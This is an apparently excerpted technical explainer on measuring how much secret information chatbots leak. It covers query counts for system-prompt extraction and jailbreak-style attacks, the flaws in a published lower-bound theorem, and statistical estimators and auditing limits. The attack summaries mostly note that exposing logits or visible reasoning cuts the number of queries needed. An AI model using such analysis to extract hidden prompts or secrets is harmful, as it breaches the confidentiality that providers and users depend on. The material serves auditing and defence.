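- Within one conversation the model reads its own earlier answers and may simply stick to them.
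- A provider may store an answer and serve it again, in which case the second copy adds nothing.
- Under greedy decoding every response has probability 0 or 1, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) notes, so repeating a prompt is pointless.
- The observer may not know the channel. If an unknown part of the system prompt shifts the rate of "yes" by five points in either direction, thousands of answers will pin down the rate without showing how much of it is due to the secret bit.

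Dependence between responses can also make the total leak larger than the sum of the individual leaks, as in the two-coin program from Chothia and colleagues. An auditor who adds up leaks therefore has to know that the responses share no hidden randomness.

### Counting queries on real models

Kaneko and Baldwin looked for this trade-off between leakage and number of attempts in attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They define the leaked bits per query as the mutual information between what the attacker sees after one query and the target property the attacker wants to learn. Each attack tried to recover a system prompt, get harmful content from a model trained to refuse it, or recover text that the researchers had tried to make a model forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with scores for its tokens (logits),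 the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three.

They then plotted the number of queries an attack took against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that halving the leak doubles the number of queries needed. Attacks that revised their prompts after reading each reply had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 on all seven models. Attacks that only reworded a fixed set of prompts, without using the replies, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed with answers alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full visible reasoning.

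### Does the theorem hold?

Kaneko and Baldwin compare their data with a theorem that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the chance of error to ε, where I is the leakage per query in bits. This is false as a general lower bound. For example, a chatbot that truthfully states a hidden fair bit leaks 1 bit per query. One query reveals the bit with certainty, but for an error of 0.001 the formula gives a minimum of log₂(1000), or about ten queries.

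The proof misuses Fano's inequality. For a fair bit, the inequality implies that the responses must supply at least 1 − h(ε) bits in total, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. At ε = 0.001 that is 0.989 bits, which a single truthful answer provides. The proof instead bounds the attacker's remaining uncertainty by log₂(1/ε) and then treats the same expression as the information the attacker must collect, which doesn't follow.

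For the yes-or-no model the formula gives 23,000, the same as the exponent shortcut. This figure isn't a lower bound either, since 13,500 responses are enough for 99% accuracy. A provider that trusted the theorem might set a limit of 15,000 questions and expect the observer to fall short of 99%, but the vote would be right 99.3% of the time.

The scaling still holds. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the right general form for even odds and a weak channel. Up to a constant factor, the number of responses is ln(1/error) divided by the Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ√(p(y|1) · p(y|0)). For the yes-or-no model this divergence is 0.0002, which agrees with both the Chernoff information and the mutual information. The agreement depends on the channel being weak and symmetric. For the phrase that appears in 1% of answers under one value and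 never under the other, the formula from the theorem gives about 1,300 responses instead of the true 390.

The experiments have a separate difficulty with the target property. For their estimates, Kaneko and Baldwin use a label for whether the attack succeeded, rather than the content of the system prompt. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, however long the hidden prompt is. The theorem also describes a secret that is fixed in advance and that each reply gives more evidence about, whereas success is an outcome of a given attempt.

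In the harmful-content attacks, a classifier decides success by reading the reply. The reply therefore determines the label, so the true mutual information equals the label's entropy, and also showing logits cannot raise it unless attacks succeed more often. This alone could produce much of the inverse relation between mutual information and the number of attempts needed. When the success rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the label's entropy rises from 0.011 to 0.081 bits, and the number of attempts needed falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

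The leak estimates are uncertain too. Kaneko and Baldwin trained neural networks to compute three lower bounds on mutual information, and used the largest as a conservative figure. Each is a lower bound in theory, but an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true value, and taking the largest of the three makes this more likely.

These problems don't affect the query counts, which come from running the attacks. The counts are decent evidence that showing logits or reasoning greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. The slopes are much weaker evidence that a measured number of leaked bits predicts how many queries an attacker needs to learn a secret.

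### A faint bias and a rare disclosure

Two models can leak the same tiny amount on average and present very different risks. The chatbot that discloses the pricing plan once in a million conversations has a mutual information of 0.000001 bits. A yes-or-no model whose answers match the hidden bit 50.06% of the time leaks the same amount.

A single observer who keeps asking needs about 3.9 million independent responses from either chatbot to guess the secret with 99% accuracy. But if a billion people ask one question each, the faintly biased chatbot leaves each of them at most 50.06% sure, while the other tells about a thousand of them the plan. Nobody using the faintly biased chatbot learns anything useful unless they pool millions of answers.

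A billion responses is a realistic figure. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands. A test of 1,000 conversations would have a 99.9% chance of missing the pricing disclosure.

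For one persistent observer, the chance of seeing a disclosure at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance per attempt. It reaches 95% at about 3/p attempts, or three million for the pricing plan. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses the same reasoning to ask whether n queries will produce a given training text with at least a chosen probability. Some values of p really are too small to worry about. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate that a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. They take 100,000 queries as a realistic budget for illustration. On that budget, an observer has about a 10% chance of seeing the pricing plan.

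A low average rate can also hide a prompt that leaks often. One disclosure in a million could come from a question that only one user in 100,000 thinks of asking, and that causes a disclosure one time in ten. Anyone who finds that question has a 95% chance of getting a disclosure within 29 tries. Jones and colleagues studied harmful behaviour rather than leaks, and found that the risk often comes from a few prompts like this. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompts in a larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for the worst of n unseen queries.

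### From a query limit to a leakage budget

A provider that limits the number of questions can turn the limit into a tolerable leak per response. The correct use of Fano's inequality is in de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, in *Best Information is Most Successful*, who study attacks that recover a chip's secret key from physical measurements such as its power consumption. For a secret with M equally likely values, an attacker with q measurements who guesses correctly with probability P must satisfy

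q · I ≥ log₂ M − (1 − P) · log₂(M − 1) − h(P).

For a fair bit, the right-hand side is 1 − h(P). The bound can be close to the number of measurements actually needed. In one example with a very weak signal, the lower bound is 1.3 million measurements, and the best attack needs about 1.5 million. The bound is looser for 99% accuracy with the yes-or-no model, where it gives about 3,200 responses and the true number is 13,500. It is still safe to use because it underestimates how many responses an attacker needs.

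Suppose the provider will accept an observer being right about the hidden bit at most 55% of the time. Then 1 − h(0.55) = 0.0072 bits is the budget for all responses together. With a limit of 1,000 questions, each response may leak at most

0.0072 / 1,000 = 0.0000072 bits,

which corresponds to a bias of about 0.0016. The yes-or-no model leaks 0.00029 bits per response, 40 times too much, so the provider would have to cut the limit to 25 questions. A majority vote over 25 answers is right about 54% of the time, so little of the allowance goes to waste.

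Maximal leakage sets a stricter limit of four questions, because each answer could multiply the chance of a correct guess by up to 1.02, and going from 50% to 55% is a factor of 1.1. The limit is stricter because the guarantee covers every prior. Repeated weak evidence improves a guess about in proportion to the square root of the number of answers, but the bound is calculated as if every answer helped as much as the first one could.

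Mutual information needs its own correction when the observer can choose each prompt after reading the last reply. Suppose an assistant's hidden context contains one of 1,024 account names and a random 20-bit code. The assistant answers yes-or-no questions about the name and gives the code to anyone who states the name correctly. Guessing a name at random leaks only 0.03 bits on average, and a question that halves the remaining names leaks 1 bit. But ten such questions identify the name, and an eleventh message gets all 20 bits of the code. The eleven messages leak 30 bits in total, though none would have leaked more than 1 bit if sent first. Kaneko and Baldwin miss this in their proof because they measure every query's leak under the observer's original beliefs. A safe budget uses the Shannon capacity of the worst prompt, which allows for anything the observer has already learned.

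The limit also has to cover every response that could leak the same secret, across all accounts. A company's pricing plan may be in the system prompt of every conversation, so an observer with 100 accounts, or 100 observers who share notes, can collect 100 times the allowance for one account. Boreale and Paolini describe the same danger for services that add random noise to their answers, because users who can repeat a query can average out the noise. Replacing the secret restarts the count, but replacing a medical history is much less practical than replacing a password.

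A per-user limit on leakage doesn't control the total number of rare disclosures, because that number depends on total traffic. A limit of 0.0000072 bits per response would still allow a chatbot to state the hidden bit outright once in about 140,000 responses. A user who asked 1,000 questions would have only a 0.7% chance of seeing it, but a billion responses would contain about 7,200 disclosures. To keep the expected number below 0.01 per billion responses, the provider would need to keep the chance of disclosure below 10⁻¹¹ per response.

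## How is leakage estimated from samples of outputs?

A budget of 0.0000072 bits per response is useful only if someone can check whether a model's leakage stays within it. When an auditor can't work out the channel from the code, they have to run the system many times and estimate the leakage from the outputs. The most direct method is to count how often each output occurs, but this usually overestimates the leakage.

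### Counting pairs

The plug-in estimator has four steps:

1. Draw a secret from the prior, put it into the system, run the system once and record the output. Repeat this n times.
2. Count how often each pair of secret and output occurred.
3. Divide every count by n. This gives an estimated joint table p̂(s,y), whose row and column sums estimate p(s) and p(y).
4. Put the estimates into the formula for the leakage measure.

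For mutual information the formula is

Î(S;Y) = Σ p̂(s,y) · log₂( p̂(s,y) / (p̂(s) · p̂(y)) ),

which is H(S) − H(S|Y) written as a single sum.

Suppose an auditor asks the yes-or-no model its question 1,000 times, 500 times with each value of the hidden bit, and gets these counts.

| Secret bit | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 238 |
| 0 | 246 | 254 |

The formula gives 0.00074 bits, about 2.5 times the true leakage of 0.00029 bits. The average estimate from 1,000 runs of this model is even higher, at about 0.001 bits.

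The runs also have to be independent, with nothing but the secret differing systematically between them. In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha tested an email anonymiser over several weeks and mixed the order of the secrets so that changes in network traffic would affect all of them equally. A chatbot's auditor needs the same precaution, because if every run with bit 1 is on Monday and every run with bit 0 is on Tuesday, an overnight model update will look like a leak.

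### Why a system that leaks nothing appears to leak

Even if two rows of the true channel are identical, their estimates will differ a little by chance. Mutual information is positive whenever rows differ and is never negative, so these errors can't cancel out.

The size of the bias follows from how entropy responds to noise. A cell with true probability p contributes −p ln p to the entropy, in nats. Its estimated probability has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the curve −p ln p bends downwards with second derivative −1/p. To a first approximation, the estimated contribution is therefore too low on average by

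½ · (1/p) · p(1 − p)/n = (1 − p)/(2n).

Adding this up over a table with k cells gives (k − 1)/(2n), because the probabilities sum to 1. Mutual information equals H(S) + H(Y) − H(S,Y), and the joint table has |S|·|Y| cells, where |S| and |Y| are the numbers of possible secrets and outputs. The joint entropy comes out too low by more than the other two together, so mutual information comes out too high by

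[(|S||Y| − 1) − (|S| − 1) − (|Y| − 1)] / (2n) = (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2n) nats.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. With 10 secrets, 1,000 outputs and 100,000 runs, the bias is 9 · 999 / (200,000 · 0.693), or about 0.065 bits. A system of this size that leaks nothing will appear to leak more than 200 times as much as the yes-or-no model.

The usual correction subtracts the bias, which must be in the same units as the estimate. *LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) defines mutual information in bits but prints the correction without dividing by ln 2. An auditor who followed the printed formula would subtract 0.045 bits instead of 0.065, leaving 0.020 bits of spurious leakage.

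The problem is worse for min-entropy leakage. Suppose the model leaks nothing and the auditor again asks 500 times for each value of the bit. The two observed rates of "yes" will differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and the plug-in formula treats that gap as an advantage for the attacker. The average estimate is 0.036 bits, more than the 0.029 bits that the 51/49 model leaks. The error also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many runs reduce it only tenfold.

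In *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage*, Chothia and Kawamoto (2014) saw this upward error in their experiments but did not yet have a correction for it. Instead, they give a confidence interval whose ends come from the joint tables with the lowest and highest vulnerability that a chi-squared test would accept as consistent with the counts. The test is reliable only if at least 80% of the cells that can occur have an expected count of five or more, so the method usually needs many more runs than estimating mutual information does.

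### Testing whether the leak is real

Subtracting the average bias doesn't remove the random noise around it, but the distribution of that noise is predictable. If the true leakage is zero and the number of samples n is large, then 2n · ln 2 · Î approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom. For the system with 10 secrets and 1,000 outputs, the average estimate under zero leakage is 0.0649 bits, and only 5% of estimates exceed 0.0664 bits. An estimate of 0.07 bits is therefore good evidence of a leak, even though nearly all of it is bias.

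Shuffling can test for leakage without the chi-squared approximation. The auditor keeps the recorded outputs but reassigns the secrets among them at random, which destroys any dependence between the two while preserving how often each secret and each output occurred. Estimating the leakage on, say, 999 shuffled copies shows how large the estimates tend to be when there is no leakage. If fewer than 50 of the copies give an estimate at least as high as the real data does, the result is significant at the 5% level. Shuffling works for any measure of leakage, and it is better than the chi-squared test when many outputs are rare and the approximation is poor.

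LeakWatch runs Java programs repeatedly, records their secrets and outputs, and uses the chi-squared test. It does its calculations with leakiEst, which Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic (*A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage*) built to analyse records from any kind of system. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, describe leakiEst's test as a variant of bootstrapping. The test generates a "no leakage" distribution from the data and compares the real estimate with it, which is similar to shuffling.

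One of the programs that Chothia and colleagues tested with LeakWatch lets four diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill, without revealing who. Each diner shares a random bit with each neighbour and announces whether the two bits differ, except that the payer announces the opposite. After 2,600 runs, LeakWatch's estimate of the leak was 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. The payer tended to announce late because they first had to send payment details to the waiter, so the order of the announcements revealed information about who paid, although their content did not.

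The fix was to make every diner wait 100 milliseconds before announcing. After 5,700 runs of the new version, the test detected no leak, and Chothia and colleagues write that LeakWatch "confirms that there is no leakage". That claim is too strong, because the test could easily miss a small leak. There are 24 possible orders of announcement and 8 possible sets of announced bits, so there are up to 192 possible outputs. With that many outputs and runs, the test would miss a leak of 0.005 bits about two times in three.

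Chatzikokolakis and colleagues are more careful, and say that a single test can't distinguish zero leakage from a very small amount. When a result is consistent with zero, they report a confidence interval that starts at zero. They tested Mixminion, an email anonymiser that should hide the order in which messages arrived. In 10,000 runs they saw 436 different outputs, and their corrected estimate was 0.0249 bits, well within the range for zero leakage. The confidence interval was 0 to 0.0414 bits. Its upper end is about 140 times the leakage of the yes-or-no model, so Mixminion could easily leak as much as that model does without the test detecting it.

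They also propose using repeated measurements to test whether the leakage is zero. If it is, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/n². Otherwise, it eventually falls only as 1/n. They therefore run the whole analysis 40 times and check which prediction fits. However, the 1/n rate appears only when n is large enough. For the yes-or-no model, the 1/n and 1/n² contributions to the variance are equal at about 1,250 responses per analysis, and a leak a hundred times smaller would need a hundred times as many responses to reach that point.

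### How many runs the yes-or-no model needs

For two secrets and two answers, the auditor can simply compare the two rates of "yes". The standard formula for the number of responses per secret value, for a test at the 5% level that finds a real difference 80% of the time, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.51 · 0.49 + 0.49 · 0.51) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

That makes 19,600 responses in total. An attacker who already knows the channel guesses the hidden bit with 98% accuracy after 10,000 responses, and so can exploit the leak with about half the data the auditor needs to detect it reliably. With only 1,000 responses per value, the test would miss the leak about 85% of the time.

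Splitting the outputs too finely greatly increases the number of responses needed. Suppose the model had 500 equally likely ways of phrasing each answer, and the auditor treated every phrasing as a separate output. The leakage would be the same, but the chi-squared test would need about 290,000 responses because the same small signal would be spread over 1,000 columns, each with its own sampling noise.

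Grouping the phrasings back into "yes" and "no" solves the problem here. In general, grouping outputs can only lower the leakage or leave it unchanged, so measuring grouped outputs estimates a lower bound on the leakage from the original outputs. An auditor who grouped the answers by length instead might find no leak.

### Pairs that never appear

This problem is most severe for long responses, because a model may never produce the same text twice. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 long responses, 500 for each value of a hidden bit, and all of them are different. Each response then appears with only one value of the bit, so it seems to identify the secret perfectly. The plug-in estimate is 1 bit, the maximum, regardless of the true leakage. The bias formula subtracts 0.72 bits and leaves 0.28, which is equally meaningless.

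The formula can also subtract far too much, because it assumes that every secret can produce every output. The six-digit code checker breaks this assumption because, for a fixed guess, each code gives only one answer. LeakWatch's stopping rule would require at least four runs for each cell of the checker's table, or eight million in total. Even then, the formula would subtract about 0.09 bits from a leakage of 0.000021 bits, and the corrected estimate would be zero.

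If only K pairs are possible, the derivation above gives a bias of (K − |S| − |Y| + 1)/(2n) nats, which is almost zero for the checker. In *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues derive a general correction that allows for impossible pairs. On a more complicated version of the diners' protocol, the formula in LeakWatch gave 0.362 bits when the true leakage was 0.503 bits. With their correction, the error was less than 0.0002 bits.

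But the auditor often doesn't know K. A pair that has never appeared may be impossible or just rare. Counting only the observed pairs would leave the estimate for the 1,000 unique responses at 1 bit.

Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*, borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimate depends mainly on how many species, or in this case outputs, have been seen only once or twice. If many outputs have appeared once and few have appeared twice, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

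The most successful version of the method applies this idea to each secret separately. It slightly lowers the probabilities of the outputs seen with that secret and gives the freed probability to outputs seen only with other secrets, favouring the common ones. This matters because a zero in the table means that the output rules out the secret completely, so false zeros make the rows look more different than they are. The method then computes mutual information from the repaired table and subtracts a smaller bias correction than usual.

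They tested the method on 22 variants of benchmark programs, with sample sizes from half to five times the number of cells in the table, for 88 configurations in all. It underestimated the leakage in 7 of them, compared with 50 for the standard correction and 51 for the method of Biondi and colleagues. This is an improvement for security audits, where an overestimate is usually the safer mistake, but the results may not carry over to a new system.

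The new method's improvement is mainly in the direction of its errors. It was about as accurate as the standard correction except at the largest sample size, where the standard correction did better. When the number of runs equalled the number of cells, the new method's typical error was about 4% of the largest possible leakage. For a one-bit secret, that is 0.04 bits, more than 100 times the leakage of the yes-or-no model.

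The new method had a clearer advantage on a location-privacy system with 400 secrets and 115,600 outputs. Even 819,200 runs are fewer than 2% of the number of possible secret-output pairs, and the standard correction produced negative estimates of mutual information, which can't be negative. The new estimates were safer, and they had less error than uncorrected counting at all but the smallest sample size.

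### Calculating part of the answer

An auditor with the source code can sample some parts of a program and analyze the rest exactly. Biondi and colleagues' tool HyLeak splits the program into parts at its branches. It calculates a part's probabilities exactly if the part has few possible execution paths, and samples the part if it has many paths but few outputs. It then adds the results into one joint table, weighting each part by the probability that the program reaches it, and computes the whole program's leakage from the table.

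Only the sampled parts contribute noise, and HyLeak gives more runs to the parts that contribute most. When HyLeak can establish from the code that a part's output doesn't depend on the secret, it saves runs by sampling that part for only one secret and reusing the result for the others.

In one example, a robot starts at one of 600 secret positions, takes 14 random steps and reveals where it ends up. HyLeak estimated the leakage at 1.9220 bits, with a 95% interval from 1.9214 to 1.9226. That interval is 0.0012 bits wide, which is very precise for a leak of nearly 2 bits but four times the entire leakage of the yes-or-no model.

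The method is hard to apply to a language model, whose billions of arithmetic operations don't divide into a few branches. It could help with an assistant that combines a model with ordinary code. If the code checks a password and the model only phrases the reply, the auditor can calculate the checker's part exactly and use sampling only for the model.

### Learning from similar outputs

Counting treats two outputs that differ by one character as unrelated, but a classifier trained to guess the secret from the output can generalise from one to the other. Its success rate on new outputs estimates the posterior Bayes vulnerability, which is the best success rate any observer could achieve.

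Cherubin and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour rule. They guess the secret behind a new output by finding the most similar output in the training data and choosing the secret that produced it. A variant chooses the most common secret among the k most similar outputs. Under mild conditions, if k grows with the number of examples but more slowly, the variant's error rate converges to the Bayes risk, which is 1 minus the posterior Bayes vulnerability.

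In one test, the system had 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, and added a little noise to the secret, so similar outputs usually came from the same secret. Counting needed 35,016 examples to get within 5% of the true Bayes risk, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. With more noise, the nearest-neighbour rule lost almost all of its advantage, needing 152,698 examples to counting's 152,904, while the best voting rule needed 68,058. Cherubin and colleagues also built a system in which neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets, and counting converged first on it. No single rule is best for every system, so their tool, F-BLEAU, runs several and selects the one that converges fastest.

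A 5% error in the Bayes risk can be larger than the whole leak. In another of their tests, on a randomly generated channel with 100 secrets and 100 outputs, the best possible attacker was wrong 97.9% of the time and a blind guesser 99%. Every method came within 5% of the true Bayes risk after five examples, because blind guessing was already that close. Getting within 0.5% took about 10,000 examples, and an error of that size is still nearly half of the attacker's advantage. For the yes-or-no model, the Bayes risk is 0.49, so an estimate within 5% could imply no leak at all or an advantage more than three times the true one.

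The main test of F-BLEAU on real data used San Francisco check-ins from a social network. The secret was a user's position on a grid of 400 squares, and the output was a noisy position on a finer grid of 115,600. The test used 100,000 examples to compare F-BLEAU's estimates of min-entropy leakage with those from leakiEst, which counts how often each secret and output occur together.

| Noise | True leakage (bits) | leakiEst | F-BLEAU |
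|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.988 | 2.585 | 1.862 |
| Medium | 2.638 | 2.859 | 2.591 |
| Low | 2.996 | 3.105 | 2.983 |

Counting overestimates leakage because it includes chance matches, while F-BLEAU tends to underestimate it. F-BLEAU trains a classifier on three quarters of the data and tests it on the rest, so chance matches in the training data don't improve the test result. The classifier can beat the best possible observer only by luck in the test.

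### What a failed decoder shows

A decoder's success on held-out data therefore gives a lower bound on the leakage, apart from sampling error. If the decoder guesses a fair hidden bit correctly with probability a, the posterior Bayes vulnerability is at least a and, by Fano's inequality, the mutual information is at least 1 − h(a) bits. For a = 0.51, the bound on mutual information is 0.00029 bits, which equals the full leakage in the yes-or-no model.

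A decoder's failure shows only that this decoder, with this training, didn't find a leak. Suppose the secret affects only the order in which a model lists two products. A decoder that uses only which words appear will be right half the time, however many responses it trains on, while one that checks which product comes first will be right every time.

The lower bound also depends on keeping the test data separate from the data used to choose the decoder. If an auditor tries 20 decoders on the same test set and reports the best score, part of that score is due to luck. With 250 test responses and a fair hidden bit, the best of 20 decoders that do no better than chance would score about 56% on average if their errors were independent.

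A dispute over electronic passports shows that sampling error matters even with one decoder. Some passports used to take longer to reject a replayed message if it had first been sent to that passport, which allowed an attacker to track the holder. Chothia and colleagues added delays to make the average response times equal, but leakiEst still detected a leak in most of the passports because the times were distributed differently around that average.

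Cherubin and colleagues later analysed data on the delayed version for four nationalities. For two of them, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, while F-BLEAU's classifiers were right about 51% and 54% of the time. They take this to show that attacks can succeed at those rates. But they had only about 1,000 examples, and even if all of them had served as independent test cases, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. A score of 51% is therefore no evidence of a leak, and 54% is suggestive at best. F-BLEAU doesn't provide confidence intervals, which Cherubin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

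Better decoders don't remove the need for many samples. The best possible decoder for the yes-or-no model repeats the model's answer and needs no training. Showing that its 51% accuracy is above chance still takes about 19,600 test responses, the same number as comparing the two rates of "yes".

### Training for a particular attacker

In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, Romanelli and colleagues extend the learning approach to g-leakage. Posterior g-vulnerability is the highest expected gain of any rule that turns outputs into guesses, so the auditor again needs to learn a good rule. Ordinary classifiers maximise the number of correct guesses instead of the gain, but the auditor can correct for this by replacing each training pair (s, y) of a secret and an output with copies of (w, y) for every guess w, in numbers proportional to g(w, s). The most common guess for each output in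 the new data is then the one with the highest expected gain.

In the cancer example, a correct guess of "cancer" is worth 124 times as much to the insurer as a correct guess of "no cancer". A classifier trained on the original data would always guess "no cancer", even after a positive test. If the auditor copies each cancer case 124 times, the two groups become equal in size, and the classifier learns to guess "cancer" after a positive test. Its average gain on untouched data estimates the insurer's expected gain after seeing the test result, which is 0.01464.

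Most of the estimation error also comes from the rare, valuable cases. A test set of 10,000 people contains only about 80 with cancer, so even with a perfect classifier, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 6%, or about 0.08 bits of g-leakage.

### Training a critic

Mutual information can also be estimated with a trained neural network, as in the lower bounds that Kaneko and Baldwin used. The network, called a critic and written T(s, y), learns to give high scores to real pairs of secret s and output y and low scores to shuffled pairs. If the secret and the output are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so no critic can score them differently on average.

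MINE, by Belghazi and colleagues (2018), uses the inequality

I(S;Y) ≥ (mean of T over real pairs) − ln(mean of e^T over shuffled pairs),

with the result in nats. It holds for every critic, so training tries to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best critic is the logarithm of p(s,y) / (p(s)·p(y)), and for it the two sides are equal.

The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it tends to make the estimate higher than the true bound. The NWJ bound, from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids this by subtracting the mean of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs, without taking a logarithm. On held-out data, the estimate of this bound is correct on average, but a few high-scoring shuffled pairs can make it very noisy.

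InfoNCE, by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), trains the critic to pick the real secret from K candidates, given an output. This makes the estimate more stable, but it cannot exceed log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits with 1,000 candidates.

For the yes-or-no model, the perfect critic scores a pair 0.0198 if the answer matches the bit and −0.0202 if it doesn't. The mean score over real pairs is 0.0002 nats, which is the leakage. But individual scores are about 100 times larger in magnitude than their mean, so with 10,000 responses the standard error is as large as the leakage. In practice, a critic also has to learn these scores from data, and if it overfits, the estimate on its training set can be large even when there is no leakage.

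*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples can't be larger than the order of log N if the method makes no assumptions about the distribution.

To see why, imagine a chatbot that always repeats a random 128-bit key from its system prompt, and an auditor who watches 10,000 conversations with a new key in each. All the keys are different, and every reply reveals one. But the data could look the same if the system drew its keys from a pool of only 100 million, since 10,000 draws from such a pool contain no repeats about 60% of the time, and then the leakage would be less than 27 bits. To rule this out and claim the full 128 bits with confidence, the auditor needs an assumption about the distribution of keys, which an auditor who generated the keys can make.

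This ceiling affects only large leaks. With 10,000 samples it is in the tens of bits, far above the 0.00029 bits of the yes-or-no model, so it doesn't prevent a correct lower bound near zero. Zero is always a valid lower bound, and a critic that scores every pair 0 achieves it. To show that a leak is tiny, an auditor needs an upper bound, which neither a decoder nor a critic provides.

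## Why can samples alone not certify that leakage is tiny?

Two chatbots each have a random 64-bit key in their hidden context. The first answers every message with the same refusal. The second gives that refusal too, except that with probability 10⁻⁶ it prints its key. The mutual information between the key and a single response is zero for the first chatbot and 0.000064 bits for the second.

An auditor who collects 100,000 responses from the one-in-a-million chatbot will see only refusals with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. The data are then identical to the constant chatbot's, so every estimator must give both chatbots the same score. Counting pairs, which usually overestimates leakage, gives zero here.

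Language models resemble the one-in-a-million chatbot more than the constant one, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a model sampled at temperature 1 with a key in its context always has some chance of reciting it, and the auditor has to find out how small that chance is.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the auditor sees n responses and all of them are the refusal. If the probability of any other response is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) for small p. At 95% confidence, the auditor can reject every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on p is

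p ≤ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out the one-in-a-million chatbot therefore takes three million clean responses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln 100, or about 4.6.

An upper bound on p also bounds leakage. At worst, every unusual response reveals the whole key, which contributes 64p bits. If certain keys trigger the unusual responses, an ordinary refusal rules those keys out, which adds at most about 1.44p bits. The mutual information is therefore at most about 65.4p bits. The chance of guessing the key after one response is at most 2⁻⁶⁴ + p, so min-entropy leakage is at most log₂(1 + 2⁶⁴ · p).

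| Clean responses | Limit on p | Limit on mutual information (bits) | Limit on min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 | 49 |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000065 | 44 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 34 |
| 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |

Three million clean responses are enough to show that mutual information is below 0.0001 bits. But they are still consistent with up to 44 bits of min-entropy leakage, and doubling the number of responses lowers that limit by only one bit.

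These limits require a fresh random key for every response. An auditor who tested one fixed key would miss a chatbot that reveals only certain other keys. The limits also require identical refusals, but most chatbots vary their wording. The auditor can still search varied responses for the key and apply the rule of three to the number of times it appears, but this bounds only how often the model recites the key. The choice of wording could still depend on the key in every response, and the search would not detect it.

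### Additive and multiplicative error

An estimate has a small additive error if it is within a fixed number of bits of the true value, and a small multiplicative error if it is within a fixed fraction of it. An auditor who reports zero for both chatbots without running either is off by at most 0.000064 bits, so the additive error is small. But zero is not within any factor of 0.000064, so a multiplicative guarantee requires telling the two chatbots apart.

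The same problem arises when both systems leak. For any sample size n, suppose one chatbot prints its key with probability 1/(100n) and another with probability 1/(100,000n). Each produces n refusals in a row at least 99% of the time, so an estimator will almost always give them the same score, although one leaks 1,000 times as much as the other. The same holds for any other ratio. Golia, Juba and Meel (2022), in *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator*, give this as the reason that no efficient algorithm can certify very low entropy from samples alone. They note that people who measure information flow would like to certify exponentially small leakage, such as a password checker's.

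The auditor can achieve multiplicative accuracy if the number of samples can grow as the leakage falls. For instance, the auditor could run the chatbot until the key has appeared m times. The estimated rate then has a relative error of about 1/√m, so keeping the error within 10% with 95% confidence takes 384 appearances. This requires 384 million responses if the key appears once in a million, and 384 billion if it appears once in a billion. With the constant chatbot, the key would never appear, so the auditor would never stop sampling.

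Additive accuracy has a fixed price. *Estimation of Entropy in Constant Space with Improved Sample Complexity* (2022) gives the optimal number of samples for estimating the entropy of any distribution over k outcomes to within ε. Up to a constant factor, it is the larger of

k / (ε · log(k/ε)) and (log k)² / ε².

An auditor can therefore choose an error well below the leakage that matters and collect enough responses to achieve it. With 1,000 possible outputs and an error of 0.00001, the second expression is the larger and gives about 500 billion responses for the worst distribution. For a chatbot that always gives the same refusal, the rule of three requires far fewer, because the number of responses grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

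### When the auditor can also look up probabilities

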